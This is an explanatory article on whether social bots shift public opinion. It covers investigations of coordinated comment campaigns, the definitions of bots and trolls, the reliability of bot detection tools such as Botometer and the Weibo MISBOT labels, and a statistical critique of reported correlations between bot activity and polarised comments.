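# Social bots and public opinion: what the link between bot activity and polarised comments shows, and what it does not

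## What social bots are and what shifting opinion would mean

A social bot is a social media account, run wholly or partly by software, that posts, comments or reposts as an ordinary user would. Many are harmless, and activists and journalists have built useful ones. Political bots have existed for about fifteen years. One of the earliest cases in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) is a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, in which a small network of automated accounts smeared one of the candidates on Twitter. Researchers later reported bots around the 2016 Brexit referendum and the American and French presidential elections that followed.

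The usual fear is that these accounts change what people think. One finding that seems to support this is that posts with more bots around them tend to draw more one-sided and emotional comments. It is harder to judge how much anyone can conclude about cause from this pattern.

In July 2026 nine European public news outlets, including Austria's ORF, France 24 and the German news programme Tagesschau, published *Manufactured debate*, a Eurovision News Spotlight investigation of the comments under their own posts. Their reporters examined at least 17.5 million comments left on Instagram and Facebook between April 2025 and March 2026. Iran drew more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other topic.

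The reporters mapped links between accounts and looked for repeated text, bursts of posting and odd profiles. IIBSA, an antisemitism research institute, helped to analyse the 4.2 million comments from Tagesschau's Instagram account. Its *Influence Campaign and Bot Networks in Support of the Iranian Regime* lists the warning signs for these comments, including identical comments posted within short periods, newly created accounts, long strings of digits in account names, few followers and hardly any original posts.

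Some of the results are hard to explain without automation. On 24 January 2026, during the protests in Iran, more than 200 accounts wrote the same sentence under one Tagesschau post, wishing harsh punishment on the demonstrators. More than 190 of those comments arrived within one minute. Under a ZDFheute post on 2 March, 153 of 414 comments were the same call for violent revenge on the West.

The reporters published no overall share of comments that they judged inauthentic. The largest network wrote "tens of thousands" of comments, which is under 0.6% of the total even at the top of that range. But copied text made up 37% of everything a reader could scroll through under the ZDFheute post, so the share can be low over a year and still high under one post. The true volume may also be higher, because the outlets' moderation filters had blocked some offensive comments before the reporters collected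 the rest.

That largest network supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah. Most of the outlets that found it judged that the majority of its accounts belonged to real members of the Iranian diaspora. These people were pasting slogans from a common source, as shown by a typing error in one hashtag, a lower-case "l" for the capital "I" in "Iran", that appeared on the pages of five of the outlets. Tagesschau also found what looked like separate, automated activity alongside theirs. The reporters did not establish who was behind any of the campaigns.

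Eurovision News Spotlight warns that such tactics are meant to shape how ordinary people understand the world. That motive is plausible, but the outlet's evidence consists of comments, which don't show whether anyone's opinion changed. The reporters did not measure how many people saw those 153 calls for revenge, or what readers thought of them.

### Bots, trolls and coordinated accounts

Most definitions of a social bot resemble the one Gorwa and Guilbeault take from earlier work, a program that "automatically produces content and interacts with humans on social media". Many researchers add that it must imitate a person. In politics, a troll is a person who runs fake accounts by hand, often for pay. Gorwa and Guilbeault prefer to call these accounts sockpuppets because "trolling" already had another meaning online. Coordinated accounts, whether automated or run by people, act together while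 posing as independent users.

Coordination and automation are separate properties. Researchers at Clemson University in the US identified around 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky with links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Euronews (2026), these accounts posed as Scottish and Irish people, spent months gathering followers with landscape photographs and complaints about the British government, and then switched to pro-Iranian material. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Clemson group, told PolitiFact that campaigns like this create their accounts "by hand". These accounts are coordinated trolls, but a search for automated posting could easily miss them.

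Many accounts are only partly automated. Some people schedule their posts with a program, and in the 2017 British election volunteers let campaigns post automatically from their real profiles. Researchers call these hybrids cyborgs, but they have not agreed on how much automation makes an account a cyborg.

People ignore most of this in everyday usage. American and British commentators wrote about "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" as if they were the same, and in Poland some people use either word for any manipulation. Gorwa and Guilbeault mention an experiment with "bot" accounts that the experimenter controlled by hand. They also explain that the popular statistic that bots produce more than half of web traffic mostly counts web crawlers, which index pages for search engines and don't communicate with people.

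A Russian case best illustrates the blur between automated accounts and people. The Botnadzor project monitors comments on VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network. Its team checks about 2,500 public pages a day, finds accounts with similar patterns of activity and then verifies most of them by hand. Using this data, Sokolova's *Bots On Russian Social Media* counts 7,312,000 comments by 120,000 bots in 2023. That is about 60 per account, a pace a person could manage. The word "bots" here explicitly includes the paid staff of bot farms.

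People may well have typed most of the seven million "bot" comments. Sokolova divides the pro-government accounts into a "good" group, which writes mild and positive comments, and an "evil" group, which writes angry ones about Ukraine and the West and attacks other commenters. She thinks that a neural network writes most of the "good" comments and that real people run the "evil" accounts, which produced about 73% of all the bot comments. One piece of evidence is that every category except the "good" accounts posts more on weekdays than at weekends, as employees would.

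This makes shares from different sources hard to compare. On one random day in February 2023, the accounts Botnadzor labels as bots wrote 9% of the comments under the posts where they were active. In 45 popular news communities, they wrote 22% of the comments over the year. For *Digitale Diskussionsräume*, a study by Germany's media regulators (die medienanstalten), coders read 6,485 comments under 39 news posts on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube and judged 4% to be probable bot comments. The share was markedly higher under controversial posts. The gap between 4% and 22% could reflect a real difference between Germany and Russia, but it could also come from the wider Russian definition, the choice of pages, or labelling errors.

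A researcher who wants to say what bots have caused needs to distinguish them from paid propagandists and excited supporters. The distinction may hardly matter to a reader, since an insult reads the same whoever posted it.

### Stance, sentiment, polarisation and r

Four other terms come up often, and writers mix up the first three. Suppose a city announces on its page that it will close the main street to cars.

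Stance is whether a comment supports, opposes or is neutral towards a post or claim. On a post about a street closure, "Good, do the next street too" supports the closure, while "Which day does it start?" is neutral.

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text. The comment "I am furious that this took ten years" is angry, but its stance is favourable. A program that only counts angry words would classify the commenter as an opponent.

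Polarisation is the division of opinion into opposed camps. A comment stream is the comments under one post, in the order they arrive. A stream with forty comments for the closure and forty against is polarised, but one with eighty against and none in favour is not. Some studies would still call the second stream highly polarised, because they use the word for any rise in non-neutral comments.

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together, on a scale from -1 to 1. For quantities x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

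r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Suppose five posts have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 bot comments, and 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 angry comments from people. The top of the fraction is 8 and the bottom is 10, so r is 0.8.

The square of r, here 0.64, is the share of variance that the two quantities have in common. Swapping the two rows of numbers leaves r at 0.8, so r alone cannot distinguish bots that make people angry from angry threads that attract bots.

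### Six steps from bot to opinion

The statement "Bots influence public opinion" combines several claims. For a bot's comment to change someone's vote, for example, six separate things would have to happen, and showing that each one happened takes a different kind of data.

| Step | What happens | Data that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bots post | Comments, with a reliable label for each account |
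| 2 | People see it | Records of what appeared on the screens of real users |
| 3 | People's sense of majority opinion shifts | Surveys that ask people what they think most others believe, with and without exposure |
| 4 | People write differently | Comments by the same people before and after exposure, and by similar people who saw no bots |
| 5 | People believe differently | Private survey answers or costly choices, such as a donation, from both groups |
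| 6 | People act differently | Votes, purchases, protest attendance or other records of behaviour |

Much of the research looks at steps 1 and 4 because they leave public traces. Platforms keep most of the data on step 2 private, and the substitutes are poor. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found two pro-Iranian networks on X whose posts gathered more than a billion views in the first month of the war with the United States and Israel. But one person can account for many views, and some viewers may be automated. Gorwa and Guilbeault recount that sceptics raised the same objection when researchers calculated that Russian-linked Facebook pages had reached over a hundred million views around the 2016 American election. ISD concludes that a few accounts "can potentially shape public opinion", but view counts don't show whether step 3 or any later step happened.

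Audience figures are even weaker evidence. By the end of 2023, the VKontakte groups where pro-government bots left more than 100 comments a week had a combined 62 million subscribers. Sokolova points out that the groups' audiences overlap, that some subscribers may be fake and that many real ones do not read the comments closely.

The gap between steps 4 and 5 causes the most confusion. An expressed opinion is what a person writes in public, an attitude is what they believe, and either can change without the other. Someone who sees many hostile comments may delete a draft but still hold the same view, while another reader may change their mind and never write about it. In a survey of 3,003 German internet users, die medienanstalten found that only 16% of Facebook's users write comments under news posts, so even a complete record of those comments would miss the views of about five users in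 six.

Some steps can also be skipped. A good argument in a bot's comment could persuade a reader directly, going from step 2 to step 5 without changing what the reader thinks the majority believes. Still, most of the worry about comment sections involves step 3.

### Why comments could matter

People cannot observe public opinion directly, so they estimate it from what they see around them. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann thought they do this all the time, mostly without noticing, because they fear isolation. Her theory, the spiral of silence, holds that people who believe they are in the minority become less willing to speak. Their silence makes the minority look smaller, which leads more of its members to stay silent.

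*Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter* (Gaisbauer, Pournaki and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which user comments on news articles affected readers' sense of public opinion more than counts of likes and dislikes did. Journalists pass on the impression that comments give when they quote tweets as the voice of the public. If readers treat comments as a rough poll, an operator with 200 accounts can distort their sense of public opinion without making a good argument.

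Some operators appear to choose their fake personas carefully. Among the "evil" VKontakte accounts that Sokolova examined, 66% present themselves as female, and the median stated age is 28, compared with 39 for real users. A quarter claim to be women between 24 and 30, although young people and women are much less likely than older people and men to support the war in Ukraine. Sokolova thinks the accounts are meant to sway the undecided by making support for the war look like the majority position.

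She also suspects that a spiral of silence is under way. In the 45 news communities, the bots' share of comments rose from a fifth to a quarter during 2023 because real users wrote less. The bots' aggression may have driven them off, or they may have been tired of the news. The counts would look the same either way, so experiments on comments are a better way to find out why.

The rough poll can also mislead without any bots. Gaisbauer and colleagues collected tweets by Saxon politicians, parties and media, along with the replies, around the 2019 state election and again after riots in Leipzig that New Year's Eve. Users who retweeted far-right parties and politicians were a minority, but they were far more active in the replies and mostly answered people from other camps, so anyone reading those threads would have overestimated their numbers. A study of bots therefore has to show distortion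 beyond what a few very active people already produce.

Readers may not be so trusting, either. In the survey by die medienanstalten, 57% agreed that there are now so many bots that one hardly talks to real people any more, while the regulators' coders judged that 4% of comments were probably from bots. People who believe this might dismiss a flood of identical slogans, which would weaken step 3. They might also dismiss sincere comments from people who disagree with them, in which case suspicion of bots would distort their picture of public opinion even where hardly any bots had posted.

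## How accounts are labelled as bots and comments as polarised

To compare bot activity with polarised comments, researchers must label every account (bot or human) and every comment (angry or neutral, for or against). Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of accounts by hand, so researchers usually label a sample, train a program to reproduce those judgements and use it to label the rest. Each stage introduces mistakes that affect every later figure.

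*How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes these stages for its MISBOT dataset, drawn from the Chinese platform Weibo. The dataset covers 27,809 posts, 11,393 of which Weibo's moderators or the police had judged to be misinformation, and the 952,955 accounts that reposted, liked or commented on the posts. Posts that more bots engaged with also drew more polarised comments, but the reliability of this finding depends on the accuracy of the labels.

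### From 100,000 accounts to 65,749 bots

Wan and colleagues recruited 315 annotators to judge whether 100,000 randomly chosen Weibo accounts were bots. Each annotator judged 1,000 accounts, with 20 easy test accounts mixed in. The 300 who got more than 80% of the test accounts right passed and were paid 200 yuan (about 28 dollars) each. Three of these annotators judged each account, and the majority decided its label.

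They often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several annotators, averaged 0.43. It is 0 if people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is how often two annotators agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. If the annotators called 37% of accounts bots, two people guessing at that rate would agree on 53% of accounts, and a kappa of 0.43 would mean that two annotators actually agreed on about 73%. With three annotators per account, that implies a two-to-one split on roughly 40% of accounts. Three other annotators could easily have given any one of those accounts the opposite label.

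Accounts that rarely post are hard for annotators to judge, so Wan and colleagues kept only accounts with more than five posts of at least five characters. Of the 48,536 active accounts that remained, annotators had labelled 18,132 (37%) as bots and 30,404 as genuine.

Wan and colleagues then used these labels to train 11 classifiers, programs that sort accounts into categories. Some used numbers such as an account's follower and post counts. Others used language models to process its name, description or most recent posts. The researchers trained the classifiers on 80% of the accounts, used another 10% to choose among them and kept the last 10% for a final test. Only four classifiers reached 80% accuracy, and all four relied on the text of the account's posts. Each of the four estimated the probability that an account was a bot, and the average of these estimates became the account's bot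 score, from 0 to 1.

Finally, the researchers ran this combined program on the accounts involved in the 27,809 posts. Of the 952,955 accounts, 411,635 were active enough to score, and the program flagged 65,749 of these (16%) as bots. The 541,320 less active accounts, more than half of the total, received no label.

### What a flagged share of 16% can mean

Precision and recall measure how well a bot detector works. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and recall is the share of bots that the detector flags. Both depend on the cut-off score above which an account counts as a bot. Raising this score usually improves precision and lowers recall.

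Wan and colleagues report results for two cut-offs. On the test accounts, the default gave a precision of 83.3% and a recall of 76.1%, while a cut-off of 0.75 raised precision to 97.6% but lowered recall to 52.8%. They write in an appendix that they used 0.75 to avoid mistaking genuine accounts for bots. However, the 85% accuracy they cite in the main text to defend the quality of the labels is for the default cut-off.

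Precision doesn't carry over from the test accounts to other accounts, because it depends on how common bots are. The false-positive rate, the share of real people whom the detector flags, carries over better and can be calculated from the published figures. Among 1,000 test accounts there were about 374 bots and 626 people. At the default cut-off, the detector caught 76.1% of the bots, or 285. Those 285 were 83.3% of all the accounts it flagged, so it flagged 342 accounts, including 57 people. The false-positive rate was therefore 57 out of 626, or 9.1%. The same calculation for the 0.75 cut-off gives 5 out of 626, or 0.8%.

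With these rates, one can work backwards from the flagged share to the true share of bots, s. The program flags some bots and some people, so

flagged share = recall × s + false-positive rate × (1 − s)

and therefore

s = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The default cut-off gives (0.160 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091), or about 10%. A cut-off of 0.75 gives (0.160 − 0.008) / (0.528 − 0.008), or about 29%.

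| | Default cut-off | Cut-off of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on the test accounts | 83.3% | 97.6% |
| Recall | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| False-positive rate | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| True share of bots if the program flags 16% | about 10% | about 29% |
| People among the 65,749 flagged accounts | about 33,600 (51%) | about 2,300 (3%) |
| Bots that the program missed | about 10,100 | about 56,800 |

The same 16% could therefore mean that half of the accounts labelled as bots are people, or that nearly all of them are bots and the program misses almost as many again. Both columns assume that the program makes the same errors on people who engage with news posts as on random accounts, which may not be true.

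Wan and colleagues also ran a check that helps to choose between the columns. A human expert judged 50 random flagged accounts and 50 random unflagged ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges after correcting for chance, was 0.74. Because the program had labelled exactly half of the accounts as bots, chance agreement was 50%, so the expert and the program agreed on 87 accounts and disagreed on 13. About 27 disagreements would be expected at the default cut-off and about 10 at the 0.75 cut-off. The check therefore fits 0.75 much better, as does the researchers' warning that their method may miss bots.

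The true share of bots is still very uncertain, because kappa doesn't show whether the 13 disagreements were over flagged or unflagged accounts. The share would be about 12% if the expert judged 13 flagged accounts to be people, and about 38% if the expert judged 13 unflagged accounts to be bots.

### What counted as a bot

All these rates measure how well the program agrees with the annotators. They don't measure whether the annotators were right, which depends on what Wan and colleagues asked them to look for.

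The written guide gave seven signs of a bot:

- many advertisements, more than 40% of the account's posts
- devotion to one celebrity, with more than 80% of posts about that star
- reposts with nothing original added
- many unverified and negative posts
- posts that carry an "automatically" flag
- identical posts, over and over
- illegal content, such as violence or pornography

Only the automatic flag and perhaps the repetition suggest that software runs an account, since many people repost all day or adore a singer. The guide also advised annotators to trust their first impression when they were unsure.

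Treating unverified and negative posts as a sign of a bot makes the link between bots and angry comments partly circular. An angry person who shares rumours fits that description without using any software. If annotators labelled such people as bots, the classifiers learned to do the same, since all four worked from the text of posts. Accounts labelled as bots would then write angrier comments than other accounts partly because anger helped get them labelled. The size of this effect in MISBOT is unknown because the annotators recorded a label for each account but not the reason for it.

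Annotators' expectations about how common bots are also affect how they label doubtful accounts. In two experiments, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, asked people to tell bot-like profiles from authentic ones. Before the task, participants guessed on average that 31.9% of social media accounts were bots, whereas a scholarly estimate for Twitter in 2017 was 9% to 15%. Afterwards their average guess rose to 37.8%, although part of the rise may come from answering the same question twice, as there was no control group. Yan and colleagues warn that detectors can inherit such biases from the people who label their training data.

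Yan and colleagues point to earlier research in which people dismissed accounts with opposing political views by calling them bots. Commentators have also used this habit to explain rumours. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), an October 2026 article on the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua, discusses a popular story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had wiped out Russia's bots. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that part of the story's appeal was the comforting belief that one's political opponents aren't real.

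Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed 1.18 million public checks of Twitter accounts made between 2020 and 2023 with Botometer, a bot-detection service. Accounts with political, promotional or cryptocurrency content were much more common among the suspects than on Twitter in general. Hashtags from opposite ends of American politics, such as #resist and #maga, stood out in the suspects' profiles. Fans of Korean pop groups, who post a great deal and repeat themselves, were among the least suspected, whereas on Weibo devoted fans were bots by definition. One explanation Elmas considers for the low suspicion is that Botometer's mostly English-speaking users rarely came across K-pop fans.

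Elmas also looked at days when at least five people checked the same account. Among these accounts, those that mostly replied to others had the lowest bot scores, with a median of 0.48, against 0.67 for those that mostly retweeted. Elmas suggests that when a crowd checks a combative opponent, the account usually belongs to a human. That is a bad sign for bot labels in comment threads, where combative replies are normal. Public suspicion still has some value, since Twitter suspended 22.3% of the accounts that drew such a crowd, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general, although platforms can suspend humans too.

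### The dispute over Botometer

Many researchers who studied bots on Twitter relied on Botometer, a service from Indiana University, to label accounts. It computed about a thousand features of an account, covering its posts, contacts and timing, and returned a score from 0 to 1. Botometer stopped working when Twitter tightened access to its data in 2023. A revived version has provided only past scores since September 2024.

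Using Botometer can lead to the same circular reasoning as using the Weibo guide. *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* compares the emotions of bots and people in tweets about COVID-19. It identifies bots using Botometer scores with a cut-off of 0.5, and those scores depend partly on the sentiment of an account's tweets. Some difference in emotion between the two groups may therefore come from how the researchers sorted the accounts.

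The cut-off itself causes further trouble. In Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, the main theoretical complaint is that researchers can produce almost any share of bots by moving it. Their argument uses Bayes' rule. An ideal classifier that sees an account with features x will call it a bot if

p(bot) × p(x | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) × p(x | human)

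The left side multiplies the overall share of bots by how often bots look like this account. The right side does the same for people. Choosing a cut-off amounts to choosing a value for p(bot), which is what the researcher wanted to measure. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the detector's recall and false-positive rate on the population in question and correcting for them, as with the Weibo figures above, but this requires checking accounts by hand.

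Keller and Klinger used a high Botometer cut-off of 0.76 and reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same cut-off, the share was 51.8%. At the more common cut-off of 0.5, it would have been 67%. They then examined 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts, picked at regular intervals, and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had tweeted only once, and Botometer gave nearly the maximum score to any new account with a single tweet.

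Gallwitz and Kreil also checked accounts flagged as bots in a study of tweets about vaccines. The study's researchers had shared their list of 197,971 flagged accounts. Of 121 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no automation. These included paediatricians, a trauma surgeon and the World Association for Medical Law. The other five used some automation, but none of them spread criticism of vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that social bot research is "fundamentally flawed" and said they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot.

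Gallwitz and Kreil's hand checks are strong evidence that Botometer had very low precision in these two studies, but weaker evidence that there were no bots at all. Finding none among 109 accounts is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%, or some 7,000 bots among the flagged followers. A person checking by hand could also miss a bot that imitates people well, and Gallwitz and Kreil did not examine the accounts that Botometer had rated as human.

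In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected accounts whose nature was mostly clear, such as those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and self-declared bots. They recorded the Botometer scores of 4,134 accounts every day for three months, then simulated a Twitter on which 15% of accounts were bots. At a cut-off score of 0.76, 59% of flagged accounts were bots, and about 20% of all bots were flagged. For a mixture of bots and German politicians, only 24% of flagged accounts were bots.

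The scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27.2% of the self-declared bots were above the cut-off on some days and below it on others, as were 7.4% of German politicians. Researchers who collected scores a month apart could therefore get different lists of bots.

Botometer scored very well on AUC, the measure that researchers usually quoted. AUC is the probability that a random bot scores higher than a random person. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the pandemic, cites an AUC of 0.99 for Botometer and uses a cut-off of 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on how common bots are, but precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, does. A detector that flags 95% of bots and 5% of people has a precision of 95% if half of all accounts are bots, but only 50% if 5% of accounts are.

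*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) replies to Gallwitz and Kreil and accuses them of shifting definitions. Botometer treats any partly automated account as a bot, but Gallwitz and Kreil counted news agencies that post headlines automatically, and people whose apps cross-post for them, as human. Cresci and colleagues also argue that public figures are a poor test for a detector meant for ordinary users, because media teams often run their accounts. Their main objection is that testing one detector is not enough to condemn a whole field, since other methods look for groups of accounts that act in step and never score single accounts.

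Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem". Two of them, Yang and Menczer, worked on Botometer, but they don't claim that it or any other detector is reliable. No single detector finds every kind of bot, and nobody can draw a fair sample of bots to train one on, because the operators hide. Cresci and colleagues advise researchers to publish their labelling rules, try several cut-offs and check some of the results by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had recommended much the same.

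The objection about breadth is sound, but the one about definitions does less to defend Botometer. Even if the cross-posters in the sample of party followers count as bots, along with six people whose games had tweeted for them, most of the 109 accounts still belong to ordinary people. Neither side's argument therefore justifies trusting an unchecked Botometer count.

*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how Twitter users react to fake news, reports that published cut-offs for labelling an account as a bot from its Botometer score range from 0.25 to 0.76. The researchers manually checked all 272 accounts in their sample that scored above 0.4, and kept them because Botometer produces false positives.

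Commercial figures are rarely reported with this much context. According to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), the company Cyabra classed as many as one in four replies on X as coming from inauthentic accounts during periods such as debate week in the Georgia governor's race. How many of those replies really came from inauthentic accounts depends on how often Cyabra's method flags real people. A detector with the false-positive rate of MISBOT's default cut-off would flag one in eleven accounts in a thread with no bots.

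### Accounts and comments of known origin

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators to spot inauthentic accounts by buying fake engagement. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga paid commercial sellers for comments, likes, shares and views on 126 posts that its own team had published. The team identified 30,011 accounts that delivered this engagement on seven platforms. Because the engagement was bought, the team knew these accounts were inauthentic, although some may have been run by people rather than software.

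Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the sellers' fake accounts. The averages by platform ranged from 96% on VKontakte and 82% on X to 22% on Instagram and 4% on TikTok. These percentages are roughly a measure of recall, the share of known fakes a platform caught in that time, and don't measure how many real users it removed by mistake. Researchers can't use a platform's suspensions as a standard list of bots, since an account that X would probably delete would probably survive on TikTok. The sellers' accounts mostly push cryptocurrency scams and advertisements, so a detector that finds them might still miss a carefully written political persona.

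Another approach labels individual comments rather than whole accounts. It doesn't require an account history, and it suits cyborgs, which automate only some of their comments. Matyjaszek (2026), in *Pioneering Bot Detection on Polish Reddit at the Comment Level*, labelled 40,791 comments by 1,418 authors on Polish-language forums and trained classifiers on features of single comments. The most useful features included whether words from the username reappeared in the comment and how random its punctuation and other non-letter characters were. The classifiers also used "XD", an emoticon popular in Poland, as a possible sign of a human.

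The classifiers performed well and still worked on comments from 2025, but they were trained mostly on bots that identify themselves. Matyjaszek had found the comments by searching for phrases such as "I'm a bot" and "beep boop" and for usernames containing "bot", which is why 58% of the sample came from bots. This method is useful for cleaning a collection of comments before analysing it, but an operator who wants a bot to pass as an ordinary citizen would avoid such phrases.

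### Labels for tone and stance

Comments are labelled in much the same way. Wan and colleagues used BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They labelled sentiment with a version trained on Chinese texts in six classes (neutral, happy, angry, surprised, sad and fearful), and stance with a version trained on examples of support, opposition and neutrality. Each classifier gives a comment a probability for every class, and the most probable class becomes the label.

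A classifier trained on one kind of text often does worse on another. Comments are short and ironic, and many make sense only when read with the post or the comment above. Wan and colleagues name the training data for both classifiers, but don't report how accurate either is on the comments in MISBOT. Readers know roughly how often the bot labels are wrong, but not how often the comment labels are.

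Even a perfect sentiment classifier would not measure polarisation. For example, one false story in MISBOT is about the last two minutes before an air crash. If every commenter wrote that they were heartbroken, no comment would be neutral, but the commenters would all agree.

Stance comes closer to what people mean by polarisation, but it is harder to label because a stance needs a target. For example, MISBOT contains a false story about the abduction of a five-year-old boy. A commenter who writes "This has to stop" under it opposes kidnapping and believes the post. A classifier could correctly label the comment "oppose", but a researcher who assumes the target is the post would wrongly conclude that the commenter rejected the story. Another MISBOT post claims that somebody has offered ten million yuan for a lost dog. The comment "Ten million for a dog!" could express doubt about the story,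 disgust at the owner or surprise, and three human annotators might well choose three different labels.

### How wrong labels change a correlation

If labelling errors are random, they weaken a correlation. Suppose that the true correlation between the share of bots and the share of polarised comments is 0.4. Reliability is the part of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences, and the measured correlation is roughly

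r measured = r true × √(reliability of bot label × reliability of comment label)

If the true correlation were 0.4, and the reliabilities were 0.5 for the bot label and 0.8 for the comment label, the measured correlation would be 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.25. This formula holds only if the errors in the two labels are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Researchers who cite it to suggest that the real link must be stronger than their figures, as some do, are relying on that assumption.

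Errors in bot labels are often related to how angry the commenters are. In a hypothetical example, three threads contain no bots, and 10%, 30% and 50% of their commenters are angry. A detector wrongly flags 5% of calm people and 20% of angry people, because angry people resemble the accounts its annotators labelled as bots. It will then flag about 6.5% of commenters in the first thread, 9.5% in the second and 12.5% in the third. The correlation between anger and supposed bots is almost perfect, even though every flagged account belongs to a person.

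Counts can mislead for a simpler reason, because longer threads usually contain both more people wrongly labelled as bots and more angry comments. If a detector wrongly flags, say, 9.1% of human commenters, whether angry or calm, it will report about 9 bots in a thread with 100 human commenters and about 91 in a thread with 1,000.

A researcher could test whether the detector mistakes angry people for bots by hand-checking flagged accounts separately in calm and heated threads. If a larger share were human in the heated threads, the detector would be responding to anger. The check of 100 MISBOT accounts used a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts from all threads, so it could not detect such a difference.

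## The Weibo study that found more polarised comments where there were more bots

Wan and colleagues took the link between bots and polarised comments in MISBOT as a sign that bots may sway opinion. But the two share nearly half of their variance by one measure and only about a twentieth by another.

### Where the posts came from

The 11,393 false posts come from Weibo's management centre, which publishes a short judgement on each one. They date from April 2018 to April 2024 and were posted by 5,750 accounts. Some describe real events. One reported that a child had cut off a customer's hair in a barber shop and that the parents had paid 11,500 yuan in compensation. This happened in May 2023, and the moderators objected only because the post presented it as recent.

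Wan and colleagues wanted the true posts to cover similar subjects to the false ones, so they extracted 1,961 common names and terms from the false posts and searched for them. They collected 16,416 true posts, 8,317 from eight verified news accounts and 8,099 from Weibo's trending posts. They assumed that the trending posts were true because moderators would have caught any false ones.

The eight news accounts have between 3.3 million and 137 million followers, so the true posts probably differ from the false ones in audience as well as accuracy. This makes any difference between their comments harder to interpret.

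### How the study measured polarisation

Wan and colleagues treated every stance or sentiment label other than "neutral" as a sign of polarisation, so a thread with a larger share of non-neutral comments counted as more polarised.

Friendly comments also count as polarised if the classifier labels them happy. One possible example is "Appreciation!", with a handshake and two likes, under a true post about thunderstorms. Comments were generally happier under true posts and angrier under false ones.

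To measure how much the mood of a thread changed, Wan and colleagues used this formula:

v = Σ |f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁)|

Here f(xₖ) is the share of neutral comments at hour k. The vertical bars turn falls into positive numbers, so v is the sum of all the hourly changes, up or down. If the neutral share is 50%, 40%, 45% and 40% in four successive hours, v is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20, although the share has fallen by only 0.10 overall.

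The average was 0.287 for false posts and 0.225 for true ones. Wan and colleagues call these changes "dramatic", and slightly more so under false posts. But v also depends on how fast comments arrive. Suppose a thread has four comments, alternately neutral and angry, and f is the neutral share of all comments so far. If one comment arrives per hour, the share goes from 100% to 50%, 67% and 50%, and v is 0.83. If all four arrive within the first hour, the share is measured only once, so v is 0. Threads under large news accounts may fill quickly, which could lower their v even if their commenters are just as emotional.

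This formula does not include bots. Wan and colleagues compared v for true and false posts, but not for posts with many and few bots, so the two averages are not evidence about bots.

### The four correlations

The evidence connecting bots with polarised comments is four correlation coefficients. Two compare numbers of bots with numbers of comments, and the other two compare shares. The last column of the table estimates how often you would be right if you picked two posts at random and guessed that the one with more bots (or a larger share of them) also had more non-neutral comments (or a larger share of them). A coin toss would be right half the time. The percentages are rough because the formula behind them, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assumes bell-shaped data, and real comment counts are not bell-shaped.

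| Comparison | r | Shared variance (r²) | Guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bots and number of comments with a non-neutral stance | 0.6661 | 44% | 73% |
| Number of bots and number of comments with a non-neutral sentiment | 0.6750 | 46% | 74% |
| Share of bots and share of comments with a non-neutral stance | 0.2040 | 4% | 57% |
| Share of bots and share of comments with a non-neutral sentiment | 0.2499 | 6% | 58% |

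The correlations between counts are much higher, at least partly because long threads contain more of everything. Shares are a better measure of whether a higher proportion of bots goes with a more one-sided or emotional comment section. The link between shares is weak, with a linear relationship accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the comments.

The link is weak, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 27,809 posts, chance alone would rarely produce an r above 0.02. The posts are not fully independent, since the 11,393 false ones cover only 2,270 stories and many are near copies, but that is not enough to explain an r of 0.20.

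Wan and colleagues do not specify whether the "number of social bots" includes accounts that only reposted or liked a post. Most of the bots' activity was probably not commenting. On average, bots made up 29.3% of the accounts that reposted a false post and 10.9% of those that commented on it. For true posts, the figures were 31.1% and 14.7%. A bot that only reposts adds no comment for others to react to, although it may bring in more readers.

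### From "might influence" to "manipulating"

In the main text, Wan and colleagues report only the two higher figures, call them "strong correlations" and infer that bots "might influence public opinion". The main text omits the much weaker link for shares. An appendix gives all four figures and repeats both the inference and the description of the coefficients as "relatively high", which hardly fits 0.20 and 0.25.

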